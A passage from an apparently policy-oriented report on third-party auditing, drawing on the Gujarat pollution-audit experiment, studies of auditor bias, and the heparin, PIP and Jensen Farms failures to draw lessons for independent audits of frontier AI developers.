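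Auditors can also lean towards a client without meaning to. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe two experiments in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). In the first, people estimated the value of a fictional company that was for sale, some as the seller's auditor and others as the buyer's. Even when they were promised a reward for accuracy, the seller's auditors gave private estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyer's auditors did. In the second, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. They were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them.

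A reward for accuracy failed to remove the bias in that laboratory experiment but seems to have worked in Gujarat. A plausible explanation is that measuring a chemical concentration requires much less interpretation than valuing a company. If so, bonuses would help least with the parts of an AI audit that depend most on judgement, and who hires the auditor would matter more for those parts.

Other experiments measure what people think of auditors rather than what auditors do. In *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence*, non-professional investors saw no significant difference between replacing the audit firm every five years and replacing only the partner in charge, but they expected auditors to be more independent when the company had a strong audit committee. In a simulated asset market, Marshall (2015) found that sellers at first greatly overvalued an independent or expert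 auditor but lowered their valuations with experience, while buyers' valuations were closer to what the audit was worth. Marshall's result gives some reason to hope that customers can judge roughly how much an independent audit is worth to them, but neither study shows that a trusted auditor finds more defects.

### From chimneys to AI developers

The Gujarat scheme depended on a quantity that two teams could measure in the same place with the same equipment. Some parts of an AI audit could be repeated in a similar way. A second team could rerun a test of how often a model helps with a cyberattack, if the developer kept a copy of the exact model and its settings. It could also check who has access to the weights. But two competent teams might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Brundage and colleagues note that developers' own claims about their safeguards are often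 too vague to verify.

Paying auditors to agree with a second team could do harm where the criteria are contested. Suppose one auditor finds a real flaw with an unusual method, and the second team misses it because they use the standard one. A formula like Gujarat's would mark the better auditor as inaccurate. Auditors would soon learn to run the tests they expect the second team to run, and their mistakes would become more alike.

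A supervisor could score auditors on whether they find planted defects, so that the score depends on a known fact instead of another team's opinion. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires the monitor sometimes secretly changes the thing being monitored and sees whether the monitor reports it. For an AI audit, the supervisor could arrange for a developer to hide a known flaw in a test copy of a model, or a known gap in a set of security records. The score would only cover the kinds of flaw that someone had thought to plant.

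Auditors of frontier AI would be harder to assign at random than those in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do roughly the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, many of them in organisations with a speciality, such as deception or biological risks. A random draw among all of them could assign an expert on deception to judge a biological safeguard. Drawing separately within each speciality would fix that, but if only two firms qualify, the developer knows it will get one of them and can try to stay on good terms with both.

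Spot checks also work less well when there are few findings to sample. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor that falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance that the second team will check at least one. An AI auditor that leaves out one decisive finding would face only a 20% chance that the second team would repeat the relevant test. But there are so few frontier developers that a second team could repeat the most important tests in every audit. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments longer than a year when auditors must do a lot of work to learn about a client, and auditors of frontier developers must.

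The largest difference is probably the regulator's power. Gujarat's regulator could tell a plant which auditor to use, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Even so, about 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but the dirtiest plants may also have chosen to risk a penalty rather than file an honest report. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have substantial influence over the terms. Such developers can decline an auditor they don't like, so assigning auditors at random would require a law, or customers and insurers who refuse to deal with developers that opt out.

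After the experiment, Gujarat's regulator began allocating auditors at random for a predetermined fee, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, a research funder that supported the experiment. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, dates the official adoption to January 2015. National rules issued in August 2025 also assign environmental auditors at random, SCC Online reports. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, argues that the rules are unclear about who holds authority and not transparent enough, which could undermine the auditors' credibility. Adoption suggests that Indian authorities found the idea practical, but it doesn't show whether the benefits last. Duflo and colleagues measured results over two years and warned that the second team might eventually start colluding with the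 auditors.

Neither Gujarat experiment tested shared audits, but sharing could save enough time to allow this kind of supervision. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a shared audit for ten buyers takes 40 days, including the time the buyers spend reading the report. If a second team repeated all of it, the total would be 80 days, a third less than ten separate audits would take.

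## Statistical studies: what audit records show about auditors

In Gujarat, a second team went back to the same chimneys, so researchers could tell what the first team should have written down. Few other audits come with such a check. The auditors' own records exist in great numbers, but they mix two things together:

violations recorded = violations present × share that the auditor finds and writes down

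An auditor who records six violations at a factory may have found all of them, or may have missed or ignored others. Researchers can't tell which from one record. With thousands of records, they can compare several audits of the same factory and see whether the count changes with something unrelated to the factory's condition, such as which auditor was free that week. If it does, the difference probably comes from the auditors.

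### Training, familiarity and payment

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed the records of one of the world's largest social auditing firms. Social auditors check working conditions at factories that supply clothing, toys and other goods to well-known brands. The records covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors answered a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about matters such as child labour, working hours, pay and fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

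Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different audits of the same factory. They also adjusted for the year, the size of the team and, because factories tend to improve after each audit, the number of earlier audits. The firm assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. As far as the researchers could tell, it did not send its strictest auditors to the worst factories.

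| Difference between audits | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all female, instead of all male | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member has taken nine of the firm's courses, instead of two | About 15% more |

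The courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a falsified payroll. Having a team member with a postgraduate degree made no detectable difference. Teams with longer-serving members recorded more violations, but each additional year of service added less. One explanation for the results on gender, from the auditors whom Short and colleagues interviewed, is that most factory workers in these industries are women and talk more openly to other women.

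The Gujarat experiment changed who paid the auditor and who chose the auditor at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. In these files, the buyer nearly always decided which factory to audit and who would pay, so the 8% figure for payment is closer to the effect of payment alone. It is much smaller than the difference in Gujarat, where auditors under the usual system reported about a third of the violations that the second team measured. The two studies measure different things, but the comparison suggests that letting a factory choose its auditor does more harm than making it pay for the audit.

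Nobody assigned these auditors or payers at random, so Short and colleagues can't rule out hidden differences between the audits. The familiarity result is the hardest to interpret. A returning auditor may report fewer defects because they have become too friendly with the managers or keep checking the same things. But the managers may also have fixed what that auditor complained about, in which case the lower count is accurate. The study gives a locked fire exit the same weight as a missing first-aid kit, so it can't show whether auditors miss serious defects as often as small ones.

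### Late in the day, and after a bad restaurant

*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020), a study of food-safety inspections, makes a more tightly controlled comparison, between the same inspector's visits to the same kitchen on different days. The data cover 12,017 inspections by 86 health inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors recorded an average of 2.4 violations per inspection.

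Inspectors recorded 3.7% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, according to the paper's online supplement. At that rate, an inspector records about 14% fewer after four hours of inspecting than at the start of the day. Inspectors recorded another 5% fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. Those visits were also about 4% shorter, and inspectors recorded violations at much the same pace during them, so they probably wanted to go home rather than being tired.

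What inspectors found at one place also affected how many violations they cited at the next. Each extra violation at the first place raised the count at the second by about 1.7%. If the first place had become clearly worse since its own last inspection, inspectors cited about 8% more violations at the second, but a clear improvement had no effect. The influence persisted overnight and faded over the next few inspections.

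An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), found that inspectors had not produced this pattern by saving the cleanest kitchens for the end of the day. Places whose inspections might run late had averaged more violations at their previous inspection than the others had, 3.1 compared with 2.3.

Unlike the factory study, this one separates critical violations, which can directly make people ill, from the rest. The end-of-day effect appeared only in the less serious violations. Fatigue seems to have affected both kinds, though the evidence for critical ones is weaker. Familiarity also affected both. Inspectors recorded about 11% fewer critical violations at places they had inspected before, even though their return visits lasted longer.

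Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would record 11% more violations if their schedules never made them less strict and a bad previous inspection influenced them twice as much. The estimate assumes that inspectors miss violations but never invent them. Inspectors said so in interviews, but an inspector who has just left a filthy kitchen could also be too harsh on the next one. The study's estimates of illnesses prevented are much less reliable, because they use a ratio from research on restaurant grades in Los Angeles.

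Timing also affects the people being inspected. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found that US nursing homes relaxed after an inspection and worked harder as the next one approached. Inspections were usually unannounced, but homes could guess roughly when they would happen. Patient survival followed the same pattern, which is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on anything an inspector wrote. The researchers estimate that making the dates unpredictable would increase effort as much as inspecting 10% more often.

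### Garages that compete for drivers

Many governments let private garages test vehicle emissions, which is the auditee-pays model on a very large scale. The driver picks the garage and wants to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. Because the state fixes the price of a test, a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and when they didn't return, the garage also lost their repair business.

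Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. The average pass rate was 93%, so for each additional rival, a garage passed a little over 1% of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The effect was about four times as large for new garages, which had customers to win, as for established ones.

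Cars in crowded areas might simply be cleaner, so the researchers looked for places where competition should make no difference:

- Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby.
- A mechanic can cheat by wiping the fault codes from a car's computer, but the wiped computer then shows some of its self-checks as incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks in cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one in later cars, which makes cheating harder. Rivals raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points each and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

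The second comparison is more convincing, because without cheating it is hard to explain why competition would matter only for cars that are easy to cheat on. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found similar signs elsewhere. The number of emissions readings dropped sharply at the legal limit, much as the dust readings did in Gujarat. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

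Competition between auditors appears to have a much larger effect in Chile than the tiny one found in New York. The Chilean government decides how many firms may test cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When the government let in a new firm, the existing firm's pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points for the whole inspection and by about 5 points for the emissions part. About 10% of cars had failed the emissions part before, so the failure rate roughly halved.

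Most of the damage came with the first competitor, and later ones added little. This would explain the small effect in New York, where nearly every garage already had competitors a short drive away. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many firms, although other evidence shows that garages there cheat.

Public monitoring stations, whose data did not come from the garages, recorded about 20% more air pollution in areas where a new firm had entered. That supports the idea that the extra passes were undeserved, but the figure may be too high. The government usually added firms because the number of vehicles was growing, and more vehicles also mean more pollution. Pass rates had begun to rise at least two quarters before the new firm arrived. Barahona and colleagues think the existing firm, which knew about its rival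 a year ahead, was building a reputation for easy passes. But an early rise can also mean that something else was changing in those areas.

They recommend giving each area to a single firm, which would win the contract in a public tender and lose it for cheating. Ireland, Portugal and Spain have arrangements of this kind. Another option is to keep several firms and assign each driver to one of them.

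### Inspectors who reopen the auditors' files

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. Every year it inspects the firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects the rest every three years. Its inspectors pick some finished audits, mostly ones they consider risky and a few at random, and go through the auditor's working papers. The auditor usually doesn't know during an audit whether the board will review it. This is an advantage over the medical-device programme, where auditors know that regulators are watching them.

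The most serious kind of finding is a "Part I.A deficiency", which means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. For example, the auditor might have accepted a company's revenue figure without testing it properly. The PCAOB (2026) warns in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are materially wrong.

The rates for the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) have moved a great deal:

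| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, which also gives rates for all inspected firms of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives the latest rates, for 2025, which were 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Audits of brokerage firms did worst, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

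The Big Four's better inspection results may not mean that supervision improved their audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the chance that random variation produced the improvement at 1 in 14,000, and concludes that either the audits, the inspectors' methods or the regulator's attitude must have changed. Ernst & Young credits changes in its own audit practice for its fall from 28% to 5%, in a statement quoted in Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*.

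The regulator certainly changed. Canadian Accountant reports that its chair left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board. An attempt in Congress to abolish the board failed. The board then cut its 2026 budget by 9%, to $362.1 million, and its members' pay by about half (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). The 2025 results appeared under what Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* calls a "mostly reconstituted board and inspection program". But the inspectors had not simply stopped looking for deficiencies, since they still found them in a third of BDO's and Grant Thornton's audits.

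The board keeps its legal powers and was still publishing inspection reports in September 2026. But its rates have the same weakness as the factory audits, because they show what the PCAOB's inspectors wrote down, so the rise between 2020 and 2023 could mean worse audits or stricter inspectors. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* cautions that results may not be comparable between firms or years. The Center represents the audit industry, which has an interest in playing down bad results, but the caution is justified. The board could find out more by giving today's inspectors a sample of files from 2023 to regrade, without telling them the earlier result. It could also publish the rate for the randomly chosen audits separately.

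The effect of supervision is therefore only partly clear. Inspections uncover careless work that investors could not have noticed, because investors see only the auditor's signed opinion. Supervision also gives firms a reason to fix problems, because the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months. It published such criticisms in two expanded reports in September 2026. But more than two decades of supervision have not made careful audits routine, as the 39% rate in 2024 shows. We can't tell from the rates how much worse the work would be without inspections, because there is no comparable group of uninspected firms. A similar overseer for AI auditors would probably expose poor work more reliably than it would prevent it.

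### One auditor's habits in everyone's report

Most of these effects are small on their own, but they add up. The firm that Short and colleagues studied could have sent either of two teams to the same factory. The first includes both men and women, is well trained, is new to the site and is paid by the buyer. The second is all male, has taken seven fewer training courses, includes someone who has been there before and is paid by the supplier. If the effects combine as the researchers' model assumes, the second team would record about 28% fewer violations.

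If ten buyers rely on one shared audit by the second team, they all get the shorter list, and none of them can tell that anything is missing. They could at least ask for the facts that predict omissions. The EMA already expects audit reports to state the number of days spent on site. Reports could also state who paid, what training the auditors had and which of them had visited before.

Sharing audits also makes these weaknesses cheaper to fix. Ten buyers who split one fee can afford a larger, better-trained team and enough time that no auditor has to finish a difficult test at the end of a long day.

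Auditors' familiarity with the company they audit is a harder problem for AI. Replacing the auditors regularly would bring in people new to the developer but lose what the old ones had learned about it. Replacing only part of the team might preserve most of that knowledge. The factory data can't show whether it would also restore the strictness, because Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if even one member had been to the factory before.

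The Chilean results suggest that letting a developer choose between auditors is risky. Most of the harm there came with the move from one firm to two, so even two qualified firms could start competing to be more lenient. Using a single firm would avoid that competition, but everyone would then be exposed to whatever that firm tends to miss. This is another reason to have a supervisor assign the work among several firms.

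A shared audit also means fewer visits. When one annual audit replaces visits from ten customers at different times of the year, the factory has a long period in which it can relax, as the nursing homes did. Unannounced checks between full audits would help. For an AI developer, these could be as simple as asking on a random day to see who currently has access to the model weights.

Supervisors of AI auditors won't be able to find bad habits the way these researchers did. The researchers needed nearly 17,000 audits to detect a 4% difference between new and returning auditors. Five frontier developers with two audits a year each would take almost 1,700 years to undergo that many. Supervisors would need to use repeat tests and planted flaws instead.

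## Case reports: audits that others relied on and that missed the danger

Audit statistics can show that auditors miss things, but they rarely show what happened to the people who trusted the report. Official inquiries into disasters sometimes record this. Three well-documented cases concern a contaminated blood thinner, French breast implants filled with unapproved silicone, and American melons that carried listeria, a bacterium that can kill.

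### Heparin, 2007–08

Heparin prevents blood clots during surgery and dialysis. It comes from pig intestines, and more than half of the world's supply starts in China. Small Chinese workshops extracted a crude form, and dealers called consolidators mixed the output of many workshops. A plant in Changzhou purified the mixture into an active ingredient for Baxter, which supplied about half of the American market. The plant was a joint venture between a Chinese firm and an American one, Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL).

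The FDA approved the plant as a supplier in 2004 without inspecting it. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008) traces this to an FDA chemist who picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu when he meant "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". He entered the right plant's identification numbers, but the software didn't flag the mismatch. The FDA had inspected the plant he picked by mistake two years earlier, for a simple diuretic and an antibiotic, and the official in charge later gave that inspection as one possible reason he had not ordered a new one.

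Baxter knew that the FDA had never inspected the plant. It relied instead on a December 2002 audit by Wyeth, another drug company, whose heparin business it bought soon afterwards. The plant had made only three trial batches by then. Baxter did not send its own auditors until September 2007. In testimony to Congress, printed in a newspaper as *Parkinson: Heparin contamination was deliberate*, Baxter's chief executive, Robert Parkinson, conceded that the company should have done its own audit before it began buying the plant's heparin.

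The supplier, SPL, also felt reassured. In *Statement of David G. Strunce* (2008), its chief executive testified that when the FDA approved Baxter's application, the company assumed the agency was satisfied with the plant's quality systems. He added that several third-party audits had found the plant compliant with GMP.

Someone upstream of the plant was mixing oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a cheap dietary supplement, into the heparin. It cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin. Szajek, Chess and colleagues explain in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (2016) that the contaminant passed the official potency test because the test measured how well a sample slowed clotting, and the contaminant slows clotting too. Purification did not remove it. Manufacturers add alcohol so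 that heparin, normally the most highly charged molecule in the mixture, drops out of the solution. The contaminant carries even more charge, so it dropped out too.

Baxter tested every batch of heparin and went beyond the official standard, but none of the established tests could detect the contaminant. Other laboratories running the same tests would also have passed the contaminated heparin. Manufacturers in 11 countries received it from about 12 Chinese sources.

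It is less clear whether a better audit would have helped. Baxter's auditors visited on 20 September 2007 and later accepted the plant's response to the problems they raised. When FDA inspectors spent five days there the following February, they found enough problems to block its exports. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008), the plant had no evidence that its process reliably removed impurities, and it had used crude heparin from a workshop it had judged unacceptable in a preliminary audit. The House investigators concluded that either Baxter's auditors were less than competent or the plant had deteriorated sharply within five months. But the FDA's inspectors had an advantage because they knew that patients were dying.

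Strunce denied any connection between the FDA's findings and the contamination, saying that nobody could have detected the contaminant with the tests then in use. He is right about the tests, but an auditor did not need a chemical test to notice that the plant was buying from a workshop it had rejected. Baxter's auditors had accepted an assurance that SPL audited its workshops every year. Parkinson thought it unclear whether an earlier audit by Baxter would have caught the contaminant. An audit in 2004 probably wouldn't have, because contaminated crude heparin did not enter the world's supply until about May 2006, according to *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

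The House investigators linked contaminated heparin to at least 81 deaths and hundreds of severe allergic reactions. *Congressmen Slam FDA's Handling of Investigation Into Tainted Chinese Heparin* (Brennan, 2016) reports that members of Congress later spoke of 149 deaths. Both totals are uncertain. The FDA analysed 94 reports of deaths among heparin patients, but only 13 gave the batch number, and many of the patients were already very ill. The evidence that the contaminant caused harm is much stronger. Scientists reproduced the drop in blood pressure in animals, and dialysis centres that reported reactions were more likely to have used Baxter's heparin.

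The body that sets US drug standards added two tests for the contaminant within three months, and in 2009 it replaced the clotting test with one that measures heparin's action more specifically. The law changed more slowly. In 2008, two Chinese consolidators refused to give FDA inspectors full access, and the agency marked both files "no action indicated". A 2012 US law allowed the FDA to treat a factory's drugs as adulterated if the factory refuses or limits an inspection. In Europe, a 2011 directive on falsified medicines required drug makers to audit the sites that make their active ingredients.

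The episode also led drug companies to found Rx-360. Only 16% of people polled at its launch could audit all their suppliers, according to Chemistry World's *Consortium aims to tighten pharmaceutical supply chain security*. VanTrieste, Rx-360's founding chair, argued that a shared audit could also cover where a supplier's raw materials came from. In the heparin case, that could have brought an auditor closer to the workshops.

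VanTrieste also argued that customers could uncover deception by sharing information. *New Coalition Aims to Improve Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (Bush, 2009) recounts his example of a factory that could plausibly make the 100 kilos of citric acid that one customer buys each year. If 50 customers compared notes and found that they bought 10,000 kilos, they might realise that the plant they had visited was a "show factory" and that the goods came from somewhere else. The worry was realistic, since the FDA sent a warning letter to a Chinese company for posing as a heparin manufacturer, according to The Gold Sheet's *'Show' and 'Shadow' Heparin Facilities Targeted in Pair of FDA Warning Letters*.

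### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Throughout this time, its implants carried the CE mark, which allows a device to be sold anywhere in the EU. To use the mark, PIP needed approval from a "notified body", a private firm that a government authorises to assess medical devices. EU law let the manufacturer choose the firm, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. Surgeons and patients across Europe therefore relied on one audit that the manufacturer had commissioned.

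TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system by checking whether the company had suitable written procedures for design, production and inspection, and whether it appeared to follow them. For high-risk devices, the notified body also reviewed a file describing the product. These checks can work well when an honest manufacturer makes mistakes, but they can miss a manufacturer that writes down one recipe and uses another, because its documents can still be excellent.

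TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. PIP's founder later admitted that he had told his staff to hide the unapproved silicone before the auditors came. The fraud ended in 2010, when the French regulator inspected the factory after doctors reported an unusually high number of ruptured implants. A French court convicted the founder of fraud in 2013. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants, and many had them surgically removed.

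One of these women, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. This is plausible, but PIP did buy some approved gel, so it could have shown an invoice to an auditor who asked for one. The auditor would have found the fraud only by comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made. VanTrieste proposed the same kind of check for citric acid. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly compare the computing power the company used with the training runs it declared.

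The German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law had required of TÜV Rheinland. The judges ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at business records. But it had to be alert and, if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, take all necessary steps. They also held that its work was meant to protect patients, but that whether patients could claim damages depended on each country's law.

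This rule is weak because an auditor who looks at very little will seldom find evidence that would oblige it to look harder. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. In 2018, however, France's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had cleared the same auditor, TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found it negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintains that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it.

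Regulators had begun to close the gap before the 2017 ruling. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years and check whether purchases of critical materials match the quantity of finished products. The ruling created some doubt about the need for these visits, as Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported. Less than two months later, the EU adopted a new regulation on medical devices that made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years and required auditors to test samples. Five years is a long interval, but a company committing fraud can no longer be sure of having time to hide the evidence before an audit.

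### Jensen Farms, 2011

On 25 July 2011, an auditor spent about four hours at the plant where Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, washed and packed cantaloupes. He gave the plant a score of 96% and a rating of "superior". Within weeks, people who had eaten the melons were falling ill. In September, FDA inspectors took 39 samples at the plant and found listeria in 13. The final official count was 147 people ill and 33 dead.

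The most detailed account is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012). Most large retailers required growers to have a third-party audit. Jensen Farms chose Primus Labs, one of the largest food-safety auditors, from one retailer's list of about ten acceptable auditors. Primus subcontracted the audit to a smaller company, Bio Food Safety.

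The auditor noticed the main problem. He wrote on the front page that the farm put nothing in the wash water to kill germs, which the FDA considered a probable cause of the outbreak. But he took off no points for it. Under Primus's rules, a farm lost points only for breaking FDA regulations, and the FDA had no regulations on washing melons, only guidance. The president of Bio Food Safety told investigators that "guidelines are opinions" and "regulations are law". The auditor did mark the farm down for wooden tables, open doors and a lack of hot water for washing hands.

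A retailer could have seen the danger by comparing the front pages of the 2010 and 2011 audit reports. The farm had used chlorine in 2010 and stopped in 2011, yet its score rose from 95% to 96%. The farm's distributor could not recall any buyer asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

The auditing firm also had a conflict of interest. Its president had consulted for Jensen Farms and had done the 2010 audit himself. The farm's owners said he then called their old cooling equipment a food-safety "hotspot" and suggested replacing it. He told investigators he didn't remember whether he had given advice. The farm bought second-hand equipment made for potatoes, which was hard to clean and which the FDA considered another probable cause of the outbreak. In 2011 the firm sent a different auditor, who could not have criticised the replacement equipment without questioning a purchase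 his boss had apparently encouraged. However, the scoring rules are enough to explain the high score, so the conflict may have made no difference.

The distributor had visited shortly before the audit but looked mainly at paperwork. Quality staff from several retailers had also visited. The owners told investigators that these visits and their clean record had left them with no concerns.

Retailers reacted by testing melons for bacteria, and the FDA expected buyers to demand that auditors take swabs. Members of the House committee asked the agency to regulate third-party audits (Carvajal, 2012, *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits*). A law from January 2011 already required the FDA to set up accreditation for auditors of imported food, but it would not have covered an auditor in Colorado. More relevantly, the FDA issued binding rules on growing and packing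 fresh produce in 2015, so an auditor who deducts points only for breaking regulations now has many more to apply.

### Why disasters don't reveal a failure rate

Primus carried out about 15,000 audits a year, and 98.7% of its audits in 2010 ended in a pass, which implies roughly 200 failures. The investigators examined Jensen Farms because people died. Nobody checked how many of the other plants that passed had listeria on their equipment, or whether any of the failures had prevented an outbreak. The high pass rate could mean that the auditors were lenient or that most growers prepared well. To find out, somebody would have to swab a random sample of plants that had passed.

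Case reports are also biased towards harm that people can trace. Doctors noticed the heparin reactions because they began within minutes, at dialysis centres that used the same product. If an audit misses a defect that slightly raises the risk of a common disease, there may never be an inquiry.

Hindsight also affects the reports. The FDA's inspectors found scratched tanks at the Changzhou plant, but many plants whose drugs never hurt anyone probably have scratched tanks too, so a flaw found after a disaster did not necessarily contribute to it. The inquiries are more convincing when they establish why the danger was missed, for example because a contaminant mimicked heparin in the test or a scoring rule ignored guidance. Similar failures could occur in other audits, but three cases can't show how often they do.

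### Five causes, and what sharing does to each

| Cause | Heparin | PIP | Jensen Farms | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope too narrow | Baxter's auditors accepted assurances about the workshops | Auditors checked neither purchase records nor implants | Auditor took no swabs | Eases it |
| Deception | Someone added a substance that mimics heparin | Staff hid the silicone | None reported | Eases it if customers also pool information |
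| Weak standard | Official tests could not detect the contaminant | Unannounced visits were optional | Ignoring FDA guidance cost no points | Leaves it alone |
| Auditor's conflict of interest | None reported | Manufacturer chose the auditor | Farm chose the auditor, whose firm had advised it | Leaves it alone |
| Belief that someone else had checked | Baxter relied on Wyeth's audit, and SPL assumed the FDA was satisfied | Surgeons and patients relied on the CE mark | Retailers relied on the score, and the farm on its visitors | Worsens it |

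Sharing an audit helps most by widening its scope. A customer with two days on site will look at the factory and accept what it hears about the suppliers. Ten customers who pool their budgets can pay for someone to visit those suppliers. But they have to ask for this, because a shared audit that follows the same two-day agenda won't cover the suppliers either.

Shared audits could make deception easier or harder. If one announced visit replaces ten, a dishonest company has fewer dates to prepare for. PIP had to hide its silicone from TÜV Rheinland less than once a year. But a group of customers can insist on surprise visits that no single customer could demand, and its members can compare what they have received. Customers of an AI developer could check whether the model they use behaves like the one the auditors tested.

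Separate audits can miss a danger just as shared ones can if everyone uses the same weak standard. Many companies tested heparin independently and made the same mistake, an extreme case of correlated misses. Sharing audits could make a weak standard quicker to fix, because a group with one checklist has to correct it only once.

Sharing an audit does not determine who chooses the auditor. The retailers could have taken that choice from Jensen Farms by jointly hiring one of the ten firms on the list, but a single retailer could have done the same by hiring its own auditor.

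Sharing audits does the most damage by encouraging each party to believe that someone else has checked. At Jensen Farms, the auditor noted the untreated water on the front page of the audit report, but this made no difference. Baxter inherited an audit from a company that had seen only three trial batches, and relied on it for nearly five years.

An auditor can make this mistake less likely by listing, next to the result on the front page, what nobody examined. For the Changzhou plant, that list would have started with the workshops. For an AI developer, it might include models the company uses only internally. Readers would then know which questions were still open, and the customers could decide who among them should investigate.

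## Observed practice: outside assessments of frontier developers

At the start of 2026, almost every outside assessment of a frontier developer left much unexamined. Assessors mostly tested a single model shortly before its release, through much the same interface that customers use. Since then, a few assessors have read confidential documents, worked in developers' offices and investigated a serious incident, all at the developers' invitation.

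### Testing from outside

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025. Developers and assessors signed separate, confidential contracts, so outsiders rarely knew what an assessor had agreed not to examine or publish. Assessors seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Most had black-box access, meaning they could send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A few had some grey-box access, for example to a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Hardly any had white-box access to the weights and internal activity, or saw training data and internal documents.

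Assessors' working conditions were often poor as well. Developers set low limits on queries and sometimes updated a model during a test, which invalidated the earlier results. They often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the assessor's questions, and a test is of little use to the next assessor once a model has learned from it. The documents that companies publish with a new model sometimes left out the assessor's name, so customers who wanted to rely on the result didn't know whom to ask about it.

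Nearly all of this work concerned models rather than companies. Some developers commissioned ordinary security audits, such as SOC 2 reports, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

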